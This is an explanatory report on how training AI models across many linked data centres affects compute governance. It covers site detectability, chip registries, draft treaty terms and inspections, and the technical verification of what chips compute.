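Ownership is often uncertain even for large, well-studied sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google as the owner of the chips at a 237 MW site but marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia run by the company VNET, with chips that "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An observer could estimate the power of five such sites reasonably well and still not know whether the same developer was using them all.

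Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are close to one another, usually less than 10 km apart. It doesn't try to establish which buildings work together, and notes that those it groups "may or may not be networked together". A single entry could therefore contain several separate clusters, and one training run could use buildings from several entries.

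Fibre contracts and construction are the best external evidence of a connection between campuses. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Epoch AI notes that new cables typically follow major highways. A new high-capacity link between sites with the same owner and similar chips makes joint training plausible, though the link can also be used for other work.

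Matching swings in power use would be more specific evidence that sites shared a training run, but an outsider would need detailed electricity data from every site. Sites using low-communication training also wouldn't have to work in step, so their power use might not match. Proof would normally have to come from the developer's records, an inspection or someone who worked on the run.

### Are the cables conspicuous?

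Transformer's 2025 article argued that split training would remain easy to track. Even a set of smaller data centres would cost millions or billions of dollars, which only a few technology and cloud companies could afford, and governments could follow those companies' chip purchases. A shortage of chips and suitable sites would make a secret programme unlikely. Anyone who built sites small enough to escape notice, the article argued, would still have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre, and that construction would be easy to see.

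The argument about cost has held up well. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity still costs about $38 billion when divided among twenty sites, before any extra spending on land and networks. Raising the money and obtaining the chips both leave records, whatever the size of the buildings.

The argument about fibre is weaker, because it applies mainly to developers who synchronise after every batch. Google's four-region Decoupled DiLoCo run used little enough bandwidth that existing connections can often supply it, so an official watching for new trenches might have noticed nothing. The article itself warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for both large facilities and big fibre projects.

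In the most distributed case, groups train over the internet. Kryś and colleagues warn that such training could erode detectability, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that its proposed inspections for hidden clusters face the same challenge. The minimum contribution to Covenant-72B was one machine with eight B200 chips, which would draw less than 20 kilowatts and fit in almost any commercial building, leaving nothing for satellites to find. Ansari describes the strongest sceptical position in the literature as the argument that the physical detectability of frontier runs could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

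For now, the strongest objection to that position is the number of machines required. Cottier and Bye put a B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so matching the 1 GW site would take some 60,000 such machines with eight B200s each. Covenant-72B averaged 17 participants per round. A project that recruits tens of thousands of contributors has to publicise itself, and an official could learn about it from its website. A single owner who quietly placed the machines in thousands of buildings would avoid that publicity, but would have to buy 480,000 chips and pay people to install and maintain them.

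Mid-sized sites are therefore more worrying than much smaller or larger ones. Sites of a few megawatts to a few tens of megawatts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary data centres, yet a moderate number of them would provide enough compute for a very large training run.

### Commercial developers, covert firms and states

Commercial developers have little reason to hide their sites. They need permits, electricity, investors and usually publicity, and Microsoft has advertised its linked Fairwater campuses as an achievement. Observing twenty such sites would take more work than observing one, but the work would be mostly routine. The main difficulty is finding out who uses each site and for what. A regulator could learn much of this by requiring companies to list the sites they own or rent, then checking the list against satellite images and permits.

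A large programme is harder for a firm to hide from its own government than satellite coverage alone would suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret 1 GW programme with 480,000 B200s would need about a seventh of that last group. A single 50 MW site would need only 24,000 chips, less than 1% of the group, and could plausibly go unnoticed. Suppliers of cooling equipment, generators and transformers would still have delivery records, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using to look for hidden sites. Splitting the programme helps the firm most if each site is small and each purchase unremarkable, and much less if a single investigator can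 see all the orders.

States can hide more because they control much of the evidence. A government can withhold permits, classify grid data and tell local officials not to publish completion notices. It can also supply its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some naval reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Foreign observers would still have satellites and intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses commercial satellite images to check states' declarations about their nuclear sites and to decide where to send inspectors. If a state has many ordinary data centres, though, images alone could probably reveal a large AI programme but not its full size, and a rival government might have to assume there were sites it hadn't found.

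## Treaties that register and inspect computing sites

Rival governments could ease suspicions about hidden sites by agreeing to declare their AI chips and let foreign inspectors count them. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several schemes, mostly modelled on nuclear arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups ten verification methods by the conditions they need. A country can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it can inspect sites only if the host lets its inspectors in.

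### From declaration to response

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme that needs little new technology:

1. Each country declares the data centres that house its AI chips and lists the chips in a registry.
2. Inspectors visit the sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there.
3. Security cameras and perimeter controls watch for chips leaving between visits.
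4. At sites that could support a prohibited training run, inspectors check what the chips are computing.
5. If the evidence doesn't match the declaration, the treaty's members investigate and decide how to respond.

Scher and Thiergart cover only detection, so the response in the last step has to come from other proposals. They estimate that governments with enough political will could set up the registry in under a year.

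Random sampling makes the second step manageable. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample size hardly depends on how many chips the site has, so 60 is enough for 5,000 chips or 100,000. But inspectors who want the same assurance about each of 20 sites need 20 visits and 1,200 checks. Sampling also can't reveal a site that the country never declared.

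According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets ambiguous results, it often re-establishes a nuclear facility's whole physical inventory, which is slow and costly. The AI equivalent would be a full recount of the chips at one site, and possibly at every other site that might have exchanged chips with it.

Inspectors could cover scattered sites more cheaply by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a medium rating to live video walkthroughs directed by an auditor, below its rating for physical inspection. It rates asking an owner at short notice to send back particular chips as highly as physical inspection, though nobody has much experience with this method. The request works the same way however many sites the owner has.

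### Where the scheme assumes one large site

Between the third and fourth steps, inspectors exclude facilities too small for a prohibited run, which assumes that the run would take place at a single site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding such a run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits a run at one big facility better than a run spread across many small sites, some of which have no inspector.

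Scher and Thiergart illustrate the problem with a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If all the chips had to be in one place, inspectors could ignore every smaller site. If developers can pool chips, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could do the same work, so inspectors have to monitor sites of that size too. In general, if a run needs N chips and can use n sites of equal size, the smallest site that matters has

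N ÷ n chips

A site with 5,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could correctly conclude that none of 20 such sites could break the limit alone, even though together they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Current practice is a poor guide to how often developers would split training across sites under a treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as such runs are legal, but a ban would give violators a reason to spread out. They think a state determined to break the treaty would accept that a split run needs more compute for the same result. They wrote in 2024, before Google's tests with mixed chips and before Covenant-72B. Those runs make their concern more credible, though neither was close to frontier scale.

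### An agreement that starts at 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

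The draft limits the size of training runs:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as that limit, and Covenant-72B, which used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval.

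The draft's approval rule is also written for a single site. American and Chinese inspectors must approve a run in writing while "physically present at the training facility". Covenant-72B had no such facility, because its participants used their own machines. To approve a run like that, the coalition would have to send inspectors to every participant or decide which site counted as the training facility.

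The definition of a cluster is much better suited to split training. Countries must register and monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they have links above 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last test covers low-communication training. The 2023 US order missed such training because it applied only to clusters in a single data centre, and the 2024 proposal could miss it because it applies only to clusters with fast links. Small groups of chips training one model legally form a single cluster, but inspectors still have to discover that they are working together.

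Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long an illegal run would take. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the upper limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

That delay protects the limit only if each unregistered group works alone, because groups that trained together would reach it sooner. Rahman, also at MIRI, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that registration thresholds based only on computing speed may not prevent large distributed runs.

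The timetable for bringing existing clusters under monitoring has the same weakness:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run alone. Several clusters working together could finish before the coalition had reached any of them. The timetable also allows more time than the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the threshold.

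The draft would deal with scattered chips mainly by consolidating them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a secure facility, but could still own them and use them remotely. Every cluster might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it, and the coalition could order a country to use fewer sites. The draft would also restrict research into distributed training methods that could help developers avoid monitored facilities, but methods that Google and others have already published would remain available.

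These rules would barely change where a company with five large campuses keeps its chips, but projects that train over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, would probably have to move theirs.

### How many organisations a low threshold draws in

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so the rule would cover university departments, start-ups and other firms with modest computing needs. They would have to register even if they never trained a large model. The coalition could exempt medical technology or self-driving cars from the training limits, but the chips would still have to be registered. The rule would also cover military and intelligence data centres, though the draft allows less intrusive checks for them.

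Nobody has counted the clusters above 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from 2023 for data centres of every kind, which give a sense of scale:

| Power | Approximate capacity in H100s | Data centres worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 |
| Above 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Most of these sites contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors might have to check many of them to find out. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A treaty limited to sites above 10 MW would cover a roughly similar number, while one that included sites with as few as 100 H100s could cover 14 to 43 times as many as the IAEA monitors.

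Other proposals use higher thresholds. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compare begin supervision at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. The 2023 US order's cluster threshold corresponded to 100,000 H100s. The two proposals also ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. Breaking that limit would take far more chips, so leaving small clusters unsupervised would be less dangerous.

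Under a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a tiny gap in coverage matters. The table of deadlines implies that 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in 12 days. Those chips make up less than 0.01% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and no worldwide inventory is likely to be that accurate. The low registration threshold follows from the low training limit, but it can't enforce that limit alone.

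The problem would also grow as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its thresholds at that rate, and after a few years it would be monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, which is one reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training.

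Ansari reports a more basic objection from a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure. This overstates the difficulty for frontier training, which still depends on specialised chips from a few manufacturers. The objection is more persuasive as the threshold falls towards equipment that thousands of ordinary organisations own.

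### Counting chips and following purchases

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because distributed training lets separate data centres function as one. A registry can count a chip the same way whether it is housed with 15 others or 100,000.

The MIRI draft requires each country to record the type, quantity and location of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The register must also list the connections between chips, which none of the existing reporting rules require. An inspector could then see which of a company's campuses were linked and how much computing power they could combine. Countries must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

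New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Any chips still hidden would lose value as they aged.

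Finding the existing stock of chips is harder. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a named company outside China, Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The same limit applies to a hidden network of clusters, because splitting up the chips doesn't increase their number. The limit is high, though, because a million chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if they were all H100s controlled by one organisation. That is roughly five times the compute used for Grok 4.

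Sales records can help investigators find gaps in the register. Manufacturers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei know who bought their chips, and server makers such as Dell know where many of those chips went next. Investigators can compare these records with the register and ask buyers to explain any differences. Scher and colleagues think even secret government programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels. Foreign inspectors could check only samples of the records to protect commercial secrets.

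A distributed project needs many leases, electricity contracts and deliveries, and may need more chips than a centralised one to get the same result. Rahman argues that procurement auditors can detect a private company's purchases on this scale even if it divides them up, just as banks detect customers who split deposits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring.

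These records are less reliable when a state is the suspect. A government can buy through agencies whose accounts are secret, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. Foreign investigators would have to persuade that government to open its factories and sales records, or rely on intelligence.

### More sites, more people who know

A company can run one large cluster with a fairly small team inside one secure building. If it spreads the same chips over many sites, it needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at each one. Rahman argues that each of these workers is a potential whistleblower, so an operation spread over more sites is easier to expose.

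If each worker independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with 20 workers and 87% with 400. These numbers are illustrative, and many workers might not know what the equipment was for.

Protection and money can make each worker more likely to come forward. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented disclosure, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It leaves out rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. The American Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026 according to Rahman, would pay people who report export violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays for reports of financial misconduct. Rahman proposes extending the Act to unauthorised training runs, so that an engineer could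 be paid for reporting one even if the employer had obtained every chip legally.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states. A government can recruit people for their loyalty, watch them closely and threaten their families. If these measures reduced each worker's chance of reporting to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 400 workers would report would fall to about 4%. Workers inside a closed military project would also find it hard to reach foreign reward programmes. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect governments to sign such a treaty only when concern about AI is widespread, and some people in a secret project would share that concern.

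### Challenge inspections and the nuclear precedent

A challenge inspection lets inspectors follow up a tip or a suspicious purchase at short notice, even at a site the host country never declared. Under the MIRI draft, the country would have to admit them within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

Inspectors who find one small site may be able to use its equipment and records to locate the others. But if they visit the sites one at a time, the operators of the remaining sites have time to react. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

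The draft makes that difficult. It allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each site counts separately, inspecting the 20 data centres in Scher and Thiergart's example would use up the whole allowance. Each inspection also needs the agreement of every member of the executive council, initially just the United States and China. Either could therefore block inspections on its own territory, even though each is the country the other would most want to inspect. A possible remedy, suggested in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is for an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve searches.

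Nuclear and chemical arms control show that intrusive inspection is possible. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after the START I treaty on nuclear weapons took effect in 1994. The IAEA supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The draft's challenge procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no country requested such an inspection in that treaty's first 25 years. The right to request one may deter some violations even if no country uses it, but this record provides little evidence about how a contested search would go.

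AI chips are also harder to control than the items covered by earlier treaties. Inspectors at former missile factories weighed or x-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but a chip fits in a car. From a distance, AI chips look much like other computers. Even nuclear inspectors depend on the host country for access. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, and North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

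### Halting a run at many sites

Inspectors' options after finding a prohibited run depend on who controls it. If a company is training on its own campuses, the number of campuses makes little difference, because its government can order it to stop at all of them and its managers face penalties if they refuse.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as a reliable last resort, because the operator of a monitored facility can switch off all its chips from one place. Repeating this at 20 monitored facilities would be inconvenient but feasible, though officials can't cut the power at sites they haven't found.

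Closing a single site may delay a training run only slightly. If 20 equal sites share a 100-day run and one closes at the start, the other 19 can finish in about 105 days. With conventional synchronisation, the run would stop until engineers restarted it without the missing site, though methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo allow it to continue without a pause. Stopping the central program that combines the results would interrupt training, but with data parallelism every site has a complete copy of the model, so the operators could restart from any remaining copy. To prevent this, officials would have to secure those copies as well as the chips.

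Controls built into the chips could stop a training run without a visit to each site. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that would need regular approval from several countries, and a chip would stop working if any one of them withheld it. The locks would work equally well however many sites were involved. Current chips don't have them, and Scher and colleagues cite estimates of two to five years to develop them, plus time to replace or modify existing chips.

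Until then, enforcement relies on governments. Under the draft, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit before the 36 hours are up, so the draft lets countries act sooner in an emergency. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military strikes if necessary and proportionate.

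Force becomes harder to justify when a training run has many sites. Attackers would have to hit most of them at about the same time. Some might be in cities or in different countries, and a mistake about any one could kill people with no connection to the project. Sanctions avoid this difficulty because they target the responsible company or state, wherever its chips are. But they usually take months or years to have an effect, and the run may be over by then.

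## Checking what linked sites are computing

An inspector who has counted every chip at a site still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Companies train models and serve users on the same hardware, and an agreement might restrict only training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to Scher and Thiergart's paper on verification, therefore treats finding chips as a separate goal from checking that they aren't doing large-scale training.

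Suppose that one company has three linked campuses, A, B and C, with 50,000 H100s each, and that an agreement requires it to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 100 days, each campus has 120 million chip-hours. The company declares one run, divided equally among the campuses, and says that it spent most of the remaining time serving users. The table shows how much training each block of time could supply if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed:

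| Declared use | Chip-hours at each campus | Possible training at one campus | Possible training at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 72 million | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Serving users | 42 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Idle or under repair | 6 million | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the company had actually used the serving hours for a second training run, that run would have exceeded the limit, although no campus's serving hours would have been enough to exceed it alone. The chip count would be the same either way, so a verifier can only tell the difference by checking what the chips computed, which researchers call workload verification.

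### Commit, sample, recompute and compare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides verification into four questions. Did the company do the work it declared? Does that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the company have undeclared chips? The weakest answer limits the whole scheme, because a violator will choose the kind of cheating inspectors are least likely to notice.

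Checking declared work would involve four steps:

1. During training, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data that it used between them. It gives the verifier a hash of each file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file, but it commits the company to that version, because any later change would produce a different hash.
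2. The verifier picks a random sample of the intervals.
3. On computers that both sides have secured, the verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved copy. For chips that serve users, the verifier reruns a sample of prompts.
4. The verifier estimates how much chip time the declared work needed and compares it with the time available.

As with missing chips, a modest random sample is enough. If 1% of the intervals are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The compute needed depends on how finely the company divides the run. Repeating 300 intervals out of 10,000 takes 3% of the run's compute, or about 2,700 H100s for 100 days in the example. With 100,000 intervals, it takes only 0.3%, but the company has to store ten times as many copies of the model. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the weights in those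 copies alone would fill about 134 petabytes.

Repeating the computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because rounding depends on the type of chip and the order of its calculations. The verifier has to tolerate these small differences without accepting false records. In some training experiments, the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A run that mixes chip types, as Google's tests did, would be harder to check because the verifier would probably need chips of each type.

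A company might also invent a record that passes the recomputation test. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the company to start from random weights and process its data in a random order that it didn't choose. A fixed random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes. This leaves a significant gap in checks on reinforcement learning, which is the training stage that is easiest to spread across sites.

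Another test checks for sudden jumps in the weights. In DiLoCo, the weights can legitimately jump at the end of each round, when the other sites' changes arrive, so a verifier would have to check those moments separately.

The comparison with available chip time uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

The share of peak performance that chips achieve is hard to establish because it can range from below 1% to around 90%. In the example, the declared training accounts for 72 million chip-hours at each campus if the chips achieved 30%. If a verifier thinks they could have achieved 40%, the same training accounts for only 54 million, and the other 18 million could have supplied 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training.

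That is well below the limit for one campus, but four campuses with the same gap would together have enough spare time for a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP. Distributed training makes this spare time more useful, so a verifier should set the permitted error for the company's total rather than for each site. More detailed chip measurements could narrow the gap.

### One run at three campuses

Each campus has only part of the record of a shared training run. If campuses A, B and C synchronise after every batch, each new set of weights at A depends on gradients from B and C. A verifier who has only A's files can check the gradients A calculated but has to trust those from B and C.

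Low-communication training is easier to check in parts, because A might train alone for 500 steps. The verifier can repeat any of those steps using A's files. The other campuses' work enters at the end of the round, when the simplest version of DiLoCo calculates

θ′ = θ − (Δ_A + Δ_B + Δ_C) ÷ 3

where θ stands for the weights at the start of the round, θ′ for the new shared weights, and each Δ for the change that one campus made. A's files include the updates it received from B and C, but not the training that produced them.

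To connect the three records, each campus could commit to every update it sends or receives. The verifier would check that the update campus A received from campus B has the same hash as the one B sent, that B's training produced it, and that the campuses averaged the updates correctly. The record would also have to list which campuses took part in each round, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let campuses join and leave.

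The verifier should check every average, not just a sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that someone could join stretches of different training runs and present them as one. Random sampling would probably miss the joins because they are rare, so the paper recommends running tests that need little computation on the whole record. If each round lasts 500 steps, a random sample of 300 steps would be expected to include fewer than one round ending. Recalculating every average would take little computation compared with repeating the training.

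Infrequent communication also reduces the storage the exchanges need. In a run like DeepSeek-V3's, with rounds of that length, one campus's 470 uncompressed updates would take up about 630 terabytes, compared with about 315 petabytes for gradients from every step.

Now suppose that the company declares A and B but hides C. If the other two campuses keep honest records, the verifier will find an update that no declared campus sent. Even if that file is missing, the verifier can calculate it from the rest:

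Δ_C = 3 × (θ − θ′) − Δ_A − Δ_B

With Nesterov momentum the formula is longer, but the verifier can still solve it using the earlier rounds. The result would show that there was an unrecorded contribution, but not where it came from or how much compute produced it. An average of updates from several sites is the same size as an update from one, so the source could be a single small cluster or a network of large ones. The verifier could confirm 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the real total was 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

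Models usually improve predictably with compute, so the model's performance might provide a clue. But measurements by Charles and colleagues imply that C's third of the work might lower the loss by only 1% to 2%, and better data or algorithms could have the same effect.

Campus C's work would be harder to recognise if C only generated attempts for reinforcement learning, because campuses A and B would receive those attempts as text and record them as training data. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a record that left out the machines generating attempts would cover only a fifth of the compute.

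The verifier could ask the company to show where a sample of its data came from. For synthetic data, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the company hand over the program that generated it. The verifier could then ask which declared chips ran the program and check those chips' records for the time it took.

If C trained a separate model and exchanged nothing with A or B, A's and B's records would contain no trace of C. Finding C would depend on chip registries, purchase records, inspections or people who knew about it.

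### Hardware that could collect the evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines similar tools into a scheme for entire data centres.

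| Approach | What has to be installed | What it observes | Readiness | Do sites' records have to be linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | The code, data and models each chip used | Basic features exist, but current versions are probably vulnerable | Yes, to add up a shared run |
| Network taps | Devices on the connections between servers or sites | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Researchers still need to design suitable taps and ways to interpret the data | Yes, to match what one site sent with what another received |
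| Analogue sensors | Power meters or other sensors, plus a separate trusted cluster for recomputation | Chip-hours and patterns of power use | The sensors can be simple, but interpreting the readings is unsolved | Not for counting hours, but yes for assigning them to a run |
| Oxford data-centre scheme | Inspected hardware, equipment that records traffic, and a neutral data centre | Commitments to the data involved, followed by checks on the training record | A few years of serious work | Yes, to cover a run across several data centres |

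On-chip features could give the most precise evidence. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model. The certificate could also list the other chips involved, which would help link sites.

The security of these features is doubtful. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing their own data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic and OpenMined in a trial of confidential safety tests. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. A government trying to hide a training run would be a far more capable attacker than those most commercial products have to withstand.

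Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The readings would add up correctly across any number of sites, but they wouldn't show which chips had worked on the same model unless the company also linked the readings to a particular training run.

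Engineers could add some types of taps and sensors to existing data centres. A tap on a server sending 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. A link between campuses running at 25 gigabits per second would take more than five minutes to fill the same drive, so recording all its traffic is more realistic. The verifier would still need the decryption keys, or a tap placed before the point of encryption, because companies such as Meta encrypt traffic between their sites.

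Power sensors are cheaper but less specific. A verifier might need one for every chip to keep the margin of error small. One per server rack would be easier to install but would leave more computing unexplained. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

This hardware works only if someone installs it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines a large cluster by the total number of chips one organisation controls, even if they are in many places. It acknowledges that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine the hardware layers, which focus on specialised AI chips. Verifiers would then have to rely mainly on people involved in the project.

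### The Oxford data-centre scheme

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can train across many data centres with almost no loss of efficiency. Their scheme therefore has to work for small sites as well as large ones. It would operate as follows:

1. Inspectors check the hardware in the company's data centre, then monitor it for tampering.
2. Confidential computing or special network equipment creates commitments to the data used in training. A "digital perimeter" ensures that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.
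3. The company keeps a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and successive versions of the model.
4. The company later sends the transcript in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there compares it with the commitments, tests whether it follows the rules, and releases only the result. The data centre then deletes the transcript.

The strictest perimeter is an air gap, with no electronic connection to the outside, but this would prevent campuses from training together over a network. Linked campuses would instead need equipment that records everything crossing each perimeter. In the three-campus example, the full transcript would combine files from all three perimeters, and each update leaving one campus should match an arrival at another.

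Harack and colleagues warn that a verifier could inspect all the traffic and still not understand its full meaning. The scheme also can't fully verify work that uses outside tools such as the internet, which many AI agents now do. It wasn't ready to use in 2025, but Harack and colleagues thought a few years of intense work could make it practical. The neutral data centre is the most uncertain part, because protecting it from the most capable governments would require solving security problems with no publicly known solution.

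A more recent working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres sooner, within weeks or months. Simple taps would send hashes of the network traffic to the verifier, while the company kept the contents. The verifier could later demand a random sample of the traffic and examine it inside a secure, air-gapped facility, and neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other.

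The draft aims to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. It also calls for continuous monitoring of each site's perimeter, its cables and everyone who enters. Much of this monitoring costs the same at a small site as at a large one, so dividing the chips among more sites would raise the total cost.

The checks can also raise false alarms. A hash that doesn't match may mean the company cheated, but a hardware fault or software error could also be responsible. The draft proposes testing the system to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing in advance how to investigate mismatches they don't explain. Distributed runs would need especially thorough testing, because lost connections and sites that rejoin partway through create more ways for mismatches to occur without cheating.

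The draft is a proposal on paper, and the field is still small. About 40 people attended the first workshop devoted to verifying AI treaties, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya. A meeting in May 2026 drew over 100 researchers and engineers, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists recomputation, sensors and confidential computing among the topics. These meetings suggest growing interest, but they are not evidence that anyone can yet verify a frontier training run across several sites.

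### Limits on traffic between sites

Limiting how fast sites can communicate might be simpler than checking what they compute. A verifier could enforce this by inspecting network equipment, without seeing any code, data or weights. Harack and colleagues discuss a related idea called "fixed sets", which would arrange chips so that very large models are more expensive to train. They cite 2024 research on hardware arrangements that could make prohibited work about a hundred times as costly.

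How well a traffic limit works depends on how often the sites need to synchronise. The table applies two possible limits to examples of training across sites. The figures for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 come from simulations by Charles and colleagues.

| Training method | Link speed | Limit of 1 terabit per second | Limit of 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact synchronisation in Epoch AI's 10 GW example | 6 petabits per second | Impractical | Impractical |
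| Exact synchronisation of a model of DeepSeek-V3's size | 324 gigabits per second | Unaffected | Impractical |
| Core Automation's run over about 9,000 miles | 25 gigabits per second | Unaffected | Possibly slower |
| DiLoCo with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size | 4.3 gigabits per second | Unaffected | Unaffected |

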